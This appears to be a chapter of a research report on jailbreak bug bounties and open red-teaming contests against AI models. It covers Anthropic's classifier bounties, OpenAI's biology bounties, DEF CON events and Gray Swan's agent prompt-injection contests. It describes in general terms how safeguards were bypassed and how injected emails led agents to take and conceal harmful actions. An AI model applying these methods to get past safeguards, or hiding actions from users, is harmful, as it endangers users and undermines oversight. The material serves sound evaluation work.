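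In the first bounty, testers received ten questions that did not themselves reveal anything dangerous. The choice of questions matters a great deal. Only four reports contained a good enough answer to the hardest question, while more than thirty contained one to the easiest. If all ten had been as easy as the easiest, the same classifiers might have looked much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend asking what a real attacker would need to know.

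The company must also decide how much detail counts as an answer. Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question several times, and an AI system listed the main points those answers shared. An AI grader then counted how many of these points appeared in a tester's answer. The answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the average answer from the model without safeguards. A full win required one method that passed on all ten questions.

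A threshold of half the details is cautious, because an answer that lacks the other half may not be usable. But testers who reach it have little reason to improve their attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail, and moved money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones.

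Testers who know the exact questions can tailor a method to them, so passing the whole list does not prove that the method would work on others. A company could check by testing the winning method on questions it had kept back. In its later campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their scoring sheets, to help them improve their submissions. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and scoring sheets improved the reports and made them easier to judge.

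### Choosing testers and checking their reports

Anthropic called for applications in the summer of 2024, and about 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus scored their written answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the 405 applicants with the highest scores. Most of them had tried to jailbreak models before. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company started by invitation so that staff could refine the process and answer each report promptly. Vetting also makes it less likely that the company will help someone practise getting weapons advice for real use.

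The testers attacked classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. Early access lets a company fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it against the public service. Anthropic also told the testers how the system was built, which a criminal would have had to work out.

Testers sent their reports through HackerOne, whose staff used Claude to grade them. Each tester learned which answers had passed, but not the exact scores, and for most of the programme could revise a report once. If a report seemed to pass on two or more questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchange from its own records and graded that, rather than relying on the text the tester had submitted. Without this check, a company could pay for answers its model never gave.

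### The first bounty

Of the 405 people invited, 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. The estimate is based on usage logs and a survey of 69 testers, who may have overstated their hours.

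The testers submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid and relevant. None contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports passed on more than six of the ten questions. When the graders required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no tester passed on more than six even with all of their reports combined.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. About $3,000 went to people who filled in the survey. The rest came to roughly $1,080 per valid report, or $20 per estimated hour of work. The program was cheap for Anthropic, although these figures exclude staff and computing costs. Most testers would have earned more from ordinary security work.

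Many of the top reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Testers had obtained long answers that mentioned many of the expected points but, according to Sharma and colleagues, lacked the information needed to carry out the task. The classifiers may therefore have performed better than the scores suggest. Anthropic had an interest in reading the reports this way, but it published two examples that support its view. A company that plans to pay by score should have experts read the highest-scoring answers before it reports the result.

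One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Staff then discovered that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, after a classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count the report as a win because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could also have used the error. A company testing the safety of its whole service should count such a report. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement.

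The main weakness of the result is that the classifiers were far too strict for ordinary use and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service. No participant could get past a filter that refused every request, so any company that runs a bounty should publish the share of ordinary requests that the tested version blocks.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model, which they call illustrative, to estimate what the result might mean for real attackers. They assumed an attacker who matched the best tester, getting full answers to 60% of the questions and partial answers to the rest. If only full answers helped, this attacker would get everything needed for a ten-step process about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). The true figure would probably be higher, because an attacker could ask again, combine several jailbreaks or look things up elsewhere.

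### Automated tests of an improved version

Anthropic then built classifiers that refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. This version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Claude gave a harmful answer to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

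The improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, a difference too small to rule out chance. They also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. These modest increases do not apply to the earlier version, which the bounty's 183 participants had failed to break. No bounty had yet tested the improved classifiers.

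The tests also show that an attack success rate, the share of counted attacks that succeed, depends heavily on which attacks a company counts. Claude with refusal training but no classifiers failed on 86% of the generated prompts but only about 14% of a random sample of requests from the bounty. Anthropic had removed generated prompts that did not work even on a model without safeguards. The bounty sample still included requests that testers had reworded so heavily that the answers were no longer harmful, which is probably why even a model with no safety training failed on only 16% of the sample. The graders also set a lower bar for success on the generated prompts. Safeguards can be compared usefully when they face the same attacks. On the bounty sample, a classifier that read requests reduced the rate from about 14% to 2%, and adding one that read answers reduced it to 0.5%.

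### The public test of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by its classifiers. Participants faced eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and an automatic grader showed them immediately whether they had passed. On the third day, the company announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

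Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did so in the last two. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's method was borderline universal, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. The other two winners used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 in prizes.

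Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one level. They made more than 300,000 chat requests and spent about 3,700 hours on the test. In total, 13,960 people tried, and they spent more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic used the smaller group to judge the system against people with some skill at jailbreaking. That makes sense, but it changes the success rate for one universal jailbreak from one per 13,960 people to one per 339.

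The automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, presumably because the answers looked harmful. Anthropic later found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had worked properly. Most people submitted again, and the company regraded the answers of the two people who had reached the last level but not passed it. Because so few people got near the end, even a rare grading error could have changed the number of winners.

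A real attacker would have had a harder time in two ways. Nobody would immediately tell them whether an answer was good enough, so they would have to test it in practice. They would also face a changing system, because on its normal service Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers and fix weaknesses as it found them. During the bounty, it left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone attacked the same system. But a real attacker might work for months and would have no reason to tell the company about a success.

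### What a bounty with no winner shows

Suppose that each of the 183 active testers in the first bounty independently had the same chance, *p*, of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that all of them would fail is then (1 − *p*)¹⁸³, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%. Their failure is therefore strong evidence against a chance above 1.6% per person, but it is compatible with any smaller chance. A quick way to estimate this upper bound is to divide three by the number of testers, here 3/183.

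A 1.6% chance of success per attacker would still be a serious problem for a public service, because if a hundred equally able people attacked it, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time. A bounty of this size can show that most skilled people will fail in the time available, but not that everyone will.

The public test suggests how easily a bounty can miss a flaw. If one person in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 183 will find none about 58% of the time, because (338/339)¹⁸³ is about 0.58. So the first bounty would more likely than not have had no winner, even if its classifiers had been no stronger than those in the public test. At that rate, a company would need about 1,000 participants to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

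The 58% is only a rough guide because it is based on a single success. One success among 339 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 13,000 to one in 60. If the borderline jailbreak also counts, the chance that 183 people would find nothing falls to 34%. If the rate is measured by hours instead of people, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the first bounty's 4,720 hours would produce none about 28% of the time.

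All of these figures assume that testers succeed or fail independently and with the same probability. But many jailbreakers read the same forums and start with the same known methods, so when one person's approach fails, other people's probably will too. If the 183 testers had in effect made only 30 independent attempts, the upper bound would be about 10% instead of 1.6%. The testers also aren't a random sample of the people a company should worry about. Anthropic selected them partly for their ethics, and a government or well-funded group could bring more time, expertise and computing power than any of them.

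The comparison between the two tests has further problems. Besides attacking different classifiers, the groups faced different numbers of questions on different topics. Testers in the first bounty had about two months, could earn money for a partial jailbreak, and could revise a report only once. People in the public test had a week and could use the grader as often as they liked, but could expect a prize only if they passed every level. Anyone who wants to measure whether a safeguard has improved should keep the questions, rewards and feedback the same and change only the safeguard.

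### Later versions and programmes

Anthropic has since repeated the cycle several times. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers, which testers attacked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the public release (Anthropic, 2025). When that bounty ended, the company moved its testers to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues compare results for four versions of the classifiers, counting a high-risk flaw whenever a method succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

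| Version | Model protected | Requests by testers | High-risk flaws | Flaws that passed on all eight questions | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
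| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's internal values, then a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Each change addressed a problem that earlier testing had exposed. Attackers had beaten the first version by making the request and the answer look harmless separately, so Anthropic built a classifier that read them together. That classifier took 50% more computing to run, so the company added an initial check that sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing. In the fourth version, the initial check adds almost no computing because it uses values the model has already calculated while writing its answer. Anthropic says this version adds about 1% in total computing when it protects Claude Opus 4.

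The rate of flaws fell from 0.019 per thousand requests in the first version to 0.005 in the fourth, but these rates are based on few flaws. At the first version's rate, the fourth version's 198,000 requests would turn up one flaw or none about 12% of the time. At the third version's rate they would do so about 48% of the time, so the table does not show that the fourth version is stronger than the third. The evidence for a general improvement is better when the three newer versions are combined, with eight flaws in 993,000 requests against 13 in 695,000 for the first version. If all four were equally strong, the newer ones would have eight or fewer of the 21 flaws only about 4.5% of the time. Even this overstates the evidence, because one skilled tester can send thousands of requests and find several flaws.

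It's also too early to conclude much from testers finding no universal jailbreak in the fourth version. They found four in the first version, or one for every 174,000 requests. At that rate, 198,000 requests would produce none about 32% of the time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth version, well under half the estimate for the original bounty, and one tester needed 30 hours to find the only high-risk flaw.

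Results from the third version are direct evidence that a bounty can miss serious flaws. No one in the bounty found a method that passed on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated this version's strength. A company should therefore treat a bounty as one test among several, and give some experts more time and better tools than ordinary testers have.

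Refusals fell less than Anthropic's summary implies. The company describes the fourth version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the original classifiers' 0.38%. But the first version in the table already refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests, and the second and third both refused fewer than the fourth. The fourth version's main advantage is its low cost. Anthropic measured its refusals by running it on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, which is a cheap way for any company to estimate refusals before launch.

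A count of successful jailbreaks also doesn't measure how useful the answers are. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the attacks on difficult science questions with Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74% correctly. It answered 49% correctly under one attack and 32% under the other, so an attacker would have been using a much less capable model. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces the model's abilities less.

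Anthropic at first gave testers credit to spend on its API, but some people appear to have used their access for other work. The company later replaced the credit with free access to a special copy of the model. When it calculated the flaw rates, it left out people whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked. It also asked testers to record how they developed each attack and how long it took.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the rules of the current programme, which has no closing date. Accepted testers can submit reports at any time against a copy of the company's latest and most advanced model with its live classifiers. The questions now concern only biological weapons, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.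 A continuous bounty can catch flaws that appear when a company changes its model. However, its results are harder to interpret than those of a fixed test, because the system keeps changing and there is no natural point at which to publish a count.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's first invited bounty of this kind covered its ChatGPT agent. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got the agent to answer all ten using several prompts. The company accepted only people with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same prizes and number of questions. Applications opened on 25 August, and testing began on 16 September.

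In April 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for GPT-5.5 with five questions instead of ten. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) limited testing to the desktop version of Codex and dropped the $10,000 prize, though OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that this bounty would become a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. The new reward applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July, and to GPT-5.6 and later models after that.

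| Testing began | System | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| 2026 (applications from April) | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, then later models | Not announced | $50,000 |

Shorter lists make a win easier if the questions are equally hard. A method with an independent 80% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten 11% of the time, but on all five 33% of the time. A win against GPT-5.5 would therefore not necessarily mean its safeguards were weaker than GPT-5's, though OpenAI may have made the questions harder when it reduced their number.

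OpenAI's definition of a win is strict in other ways. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a tester had to find one prompt that answered every question from a new chat without triggering the company's moderation. Someone who got the same dangerous information through a long conversation, or with a different jailbreak for each question, would probably not qualify for the main prize. The $10,000 prize partly covered this case until OpenAI discontinued that prize. In the rounds with published prize rules, OpenAI also reserved the main reward for the first success, whereas Anthropic now pays for every new universal jailbreak. Paying only the first finder limits the cost, but it gives everyone else less reason to look for other jailbreaks.

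OpenAI does not seem to have published the outcome of any of these bounties. Its July 2026 announcement did not include the results of earlier rounds, such as whether anyone had won, or the number of participants. OpenAI (2026) released the GPT-5.5 system card, or safety report, as applications for the bounty opened, too early to include a result. The higher reward does not show whether anyone had won, because a company might raise it to make testers try harder after nobody won, or to find the remaining flaws after someone did.

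Testers in both companies' current programmes must sign confidentiality agreements, so the public depends on the companies for results. A statement that nobody had won would be hard to interpret without the number of active testers, the hours they spent, the rules for a win and the share of ordinary requests that the safeguard refused. A company can publish all of these without revealing any questions or attacks. Anthropic's papers report them for most of its campaigns, so outsiders can calculate that some of the results prove little.

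### What this kind of test leaves out

Testers in a bounty usually attack all of a model's safeguards together, so a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside testing group, early access to several versions of the model, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. SecureBio found that with the classifiers off, the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testers in an ordinary bounty would probably not have noticed the problem. SecureBio published its findings 15 days after the model's release.

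An invited bounty lets outsiders attack the filters on a company's service. Open release would not replace this test, because people who download a model's weights do not get those filters. The bounty does not let outsiders choose a different harm, retrain the model to see what it could do without its safeguards, or check the company's figures for how often the filters block legitimate work.

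## Running an open red-teaming contest

An open red-teaming contest invites almost anyone to attack a set of AI models between fixed dates and awards prizes to those who do best. A bounty usually covers one company's products, while a contest often tests models from several companies on the same tasks. Organisers rank entrants on a leaderboard during the contest, and most publish results and some of the data afterwards. Because everyone attacks through the organisers' website, the organisers can also record failed attempts and estimate how often attacks succeed against each model. A standing bounty can't provide this estimate because people report only the attacks that worked. Anthropic's public test of February 2025 was a contest of this kind, limited to a single safeguard.

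Because a contest has fixed dates, nobody earns anything for a flaw they find a week after it closes, and the results soon describe models that companies have replaced.

### The first contests

OpenAI's early feedback contest for ChatGPT, the trial that Seger and colleagues cite, brought in many reports but few new discoveries. The prizes came to about $13 an entry. Because the entries were reports of problems, they also didn't show how often people had tried and failed to find one.

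The organisers of HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest, kept fuller records. They offered $37,500 in prizes and collected more than 600,000 prompts, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). They put prompts from a practice area in one dataset and leaderboard entries in another. They also set aside $2,000 for the best entry against one model, FlanT5-XXL. A separate prize is a simple way to get people to test a model they might otherwise ignore.

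In August 2023, the AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacker conference, and two nonprofits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI, held the first public red-teaming event for closed models. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organisers' report, reports that 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models on 21 topics over two and a half days. They included 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. Entrants chose tasks from a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. KQED reported that they earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

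The organisers found that the most successful attacks were hard to tell apart from ordinary requests. Models also tended to agree with whatever a user asserted. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* describes a contestant who asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy. The chatbot wrote about Qatar's large reserves of iron ore, although Qatar produces little iron. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate attacks and more about chatbots that confirm people's mistakes. A crowd is well suited to finding such problems, because finding them takes no hacking skill and they affect people who aren't trying to attack the model.

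The event was much less useful for comparing models. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a complete service with filters. The published data did not record which company's model wrote each answer. There were also only about 100 conversations for each model on each topic, if people divided their time evenly. Slow connections took up some of that time. One of the platform's maintainers recalls in *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024) that long delays lasted two and a half hours on 11 August before the team fixed them.

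### Asking for evidence of a general fault

At the next DEF CON, in August 2024, the AI Village replaced the quiz board with a test of how to report flaws. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which had staff on the judging panel. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the judges' account of what went wrong.

Entrants received a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The organisers had deliberately filled this one with claims that no model could meet. To earn money, entrants had to show that OLMo failed to meet one of these claims, that the problem mattered and that the evidence supported it. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that they had to show their requests were statistically likely to produce bad answers, rather than submit a single bad answer.

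The 495 participants sent in 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges returned most reports at the first check, usually because they contained only one example of a known kind of failure. Hackers normally prove a flaw exists by triggering it once, and many did not see why that was not enough here. So during the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single example, while keeping a $500 reward for evidence of a general fault. Entrants responded by producing single jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

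One security engineer disliked the original rule, and then disliked the second change because he had come to rely on jailbreaks. After several talks with the judges, he learned to demonstrate general faults and earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend paying a small reward for single examples and limiting how many one person can claim.

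Other problems came from haste, as the organisers had three months to plan the event and assemble it from four separate pieces of software. The judges later said that the most valuable feature they could have added to the website was a way for entrants to label each answer as harmful or harmless. More seriously, the judges discovered while reading reports that they had set up OLMo's filter too loosely. When the filter flagged a request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of refusing outright. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the parts. Another organiser could avoid this by attacking the finished system before the contest opens and telling entrants what it consists of.

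The judges also had to decide what was harmful, which sometimes depended on a user's intentions or on the laws of a particular country. They could consult legal experts, but they suspected they managed to judge every entry only because most entrants were hackers who looked for similar things. With a wider range of entrants, the panel would also need to be more varied.

The contest did lead to changes. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card had seemed to permit this use, and the developers rewrote it to rule that out. The response was quick and honest, but it didn't change the model, and probably few people who ask a chatbot about the law have read its model card.

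### How Gray Swan designs its contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that AI developers hire to test their models, ran the largest contests with published results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the spring of 2025, which the UK's AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another from late 2025. Both contests targeted AI agents. Participants in the first could attack an agent directly in conversation or by prompt injection, while those in the second could use only prompt injection.

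| | Agent contest | Prompt-injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |

In both contests, Gray Swan hid the models' names so that people would not target a famous company or a model with a reputation for being easy. In the second, the website gave each participant a different set of invented names and listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the order was random. Most models then attracted 130 to 160 people. Gray Swan knew which model was which, so unlike users of the 2023 DEF CON data, it could publish results for each.

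The agents worked with simulated tools so that contestants would not send real emails or spend real money. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of one marketing email and tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. A computer program or another AI model simulates the email system. Simulation may make attacks look easier than they are. Coding scenarios, which Gray Swan based on records of real work, had a success rate of 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for scenarios with other simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more material like the coding scenarios in their safety training.

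Gray Swan received tens of thousands of entries, too many to judge by hand as the DEF CON panel did with 200. In the first contest, an AI system gave an immediate verdict, and experts from the UK and US governments' AI institutes heard appeals. In the second, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. An AI judge then scored the agent's final message on up to three criteria, including whether it kept the attack hidden from the user, and an entry had to score above 7 out of 10 on each. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, and two used only the AI judge.

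Automatic judging works because the organisers decide in advance exactly what counts as harm, so entrants cannot win by finding a harm nobody had thought of, as the policy researcher did at DEF CON. A company that wants to measure known risks should probably copy Gray Swan, but one that wants to learn what it has overlooked needs people to read the entries.

Prizes also affect where people direct their effort. The spring contest rewarded total successes, speed, and being the first to break a model. Rewarding total successes encourages people to repeat one trick wherever it works, while a prize for breaking a model first gives them a reason to spend days on the hardest one. The organisers also released new scenarios each week for four weeks, so that latecomers still had new ones to attack.

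### How much the models differed

In the spring contest, participants broke every model in every kind of scenario. Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Claude models were the most resistant. OpenAI's o3 may look weaker than it was, because it was added late, after participants had worked out what to try.

The second contest showed larger differences between models. Attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. People broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Opus in 13. Much of Gemini's poor result came from tasks in which the agent operated a computer through screenshots, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time.

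More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, those with higher exam scores were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are. The Claude models fit that conclusion less well, because attacks succeeded less often against Opus 4.5 than against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%), and most often against the smallest, Haiku 4.5 (1.3%).

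Anthropic proposed this contest, and the paper's authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta but not Google. With names hidden and a program checking the agents' actions, it is hard to see how their involvement could have produced a seventeenfold difference. The choice of scenarios might have helped a company that knew what they would be like. The result also concerns models that are now about a year old. When Gray Swan replayed a selection of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

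### Attacks that work on more than one model

Replaying attacks also shows whether models share weaknesses. Gray Swan took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario, and ran them against 15 models. 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba.

Attacks that work on a strong model usually work on weaker ones too. Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. In the opposite direction, none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded on Opus, and 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in the spring, and had also found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses.

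Anyone can attack a downloaded copy of Qwen as often as they like, but in this test the attacks that worked on Qwen failed against Opus. That limits what outsiders can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. But contestants wrote these attacks by hand. Researchers who use the weights to calculate an attack might do better, as they did against earlier closed models.

A few participants can account for many of the successful attacks. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks in the sample, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a company trains its model to resist that one pattern, the number of successful attacks may fall sharply while most other weaknesses remain.

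In the spring, Zou and colleagues also measured how much it helps attackers to keep trying. They built a test from 4,700 successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. A single attack made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure for most models was close to 100%. The test included models that were not in the contest, such as o4-mini, so a contest's results may also apply to the products of companies that stay out of it.

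### What an attack success rate measures

The 8,648 successes in the second contest can give two quite different rates. Gray Swan distinguishes a chat, in which someone tries an attack and sees what the agent does, from a submission, in which they then ask the judges to score it. After removing exact duplicates, it counted 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions:

- 8,648 ÷ 271,588 = 3.2% of chats
- 8,648 ÷ 67,634 = 12.8% of submissions

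The lower figure is the share of all attempts that the judges accepted as successes. Those attempts include idle experiments and early drafts. An attack that worked also counts as a failure if the person never submitted it, and people submitted only a quarter of their chats.

The higher figure, 12.8%, is the share of submissions that the judges accepted. It depends on how strict the judges were and, because participants saw the agent's response before submitting, on how well they could tell a success from a failure. If participants had held back half of their failed submissions, the rate would have risen to about 23% without any change in the models.

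Gray Swan bases its main results on chats, which is the better choice for comparing models. But the overall average of 3.2% still depends on how people divided their attempts among the models. They made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5.

The definition of success matters as much as the denominator. For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. When Opus took the harmful action, it met the other conditions for success only about 24% of the time. A success rate of 0.5% therefore means it took the action in roughly 2% of chats. For Gemini the figure was about 16%. The action can harm the user even if the agent admits to it, for example by contributing to a missed contract deadline.

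The spring contest has the same ambiguity. Its 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a rate of 3.4%, but the paper's average success rate is 12.7%. Zou and colleagues divided by the number of user sessions, and one session could presumably contain several attempts.

Even the wording of the instructions can change how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which launched 22,500 attacks on five open models. More attacks succeeded with very general or very specific instructions than with those in between. Instructions with examples of harm also led to more successes, while those that defined the harm led to fewer. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a result without seeing the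 instructions. That is a good reason to publish them, although the wording matters less for comparisons within one contest, where everyone received the same instructions. Human contestants may also respond differently from the AI attacker used in the experiment.

The risk to somebody who uses an agent depends on these rates, on how often the agent meets an attack, and on which attack it meets. If one in every 10,000 emails contained a prompt injection, and each had the 0.5% chance of working measured for Opus, one email in two million would do harm. But a criminal would choose attacks that had worked, rather than a random sample of contestants' attempts. When Gray Swan replayed successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. If every injection were an attack that worked half the time, one email in 20,000 would do harm, a hundred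 times as many.

The contest was also easier than a real attack in other ways. Contestants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a criminal would have to guess much of this. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off their filters, and it disabled step-by-step reasoning in most models, although such reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 resist attacks. The rates therefore describe models without some of the protection customers have. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound for single-turn attacks and say they should not be read as measures of security in real use. A developer can use them to see whether it is behind its competitors and which kinds of task to worry about.

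### What a crowd adds to automated testing

Until recently, people were clearly better than software at finding attacks. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al.) reported that, on a selected set of tests, a crowd of people collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

Humans have since lost that lead, at least for familiar kinds of attack. In July 2026, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described in *GPT-Red* an AI attacker that OpenAI had trained by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. They tested it on scenarios from Gray Swan's second contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the human contestants when it couldn't practice on the target first, and better when it could. GPT-Red did best, beating the humans by a wide margin.

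Wallace and colleagues work for OpenAI and chose the comparison, but the scenarios came from an outside contest and GPT-Red had not trained on them. They add that people may find new situations or types of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Contestants could not have shown this, because Gray Swan had fixed the situations and the harmful actions in advance.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks in the contest's dataset worked on the new model, apart from one that the judge had scored wrongly. GPT-Red still succeeded in a little under 4% of attempts. Published attacks therefore go out of date quickly, and a perfect score against last year's contest shows little about what a new attacker could do.

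If software finds more attacks at lower cost, a company still needs a crowd for other reasons, such as deciding what to look for. CSET points out that an automated tool cannot choose which failures matter. The 2023 finding about false premises came from people who used chatbots in their own way. Once people have found a problem, software can search for more cases of it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with the image generator DALL-E 3. Human testers found gaps in its safeguards, and GPT-4 generated many more prompts based on theirs, which gave the company a test it could repeat.

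Independence is probably the better reason to run an open contest. GPT-Red took about as much computing power to train as the later stages of one of OpenAI's main models, which few outsiders could afford, and OpenAI decides what it attacks and which results to publish. Another organisation running a contest can publish results that embarrass its sponsors. Google DeepMind helped pay for the spring 2025 contest, and the contest's report describes one line of attack that worked in about half the scenarios on three of Google's models.

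The two methods are also merging, as contestants now use AI agents. Gray Swan's current rules require a person to direct each agent, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent's misbehavior.

### Who still takes part, and what they get

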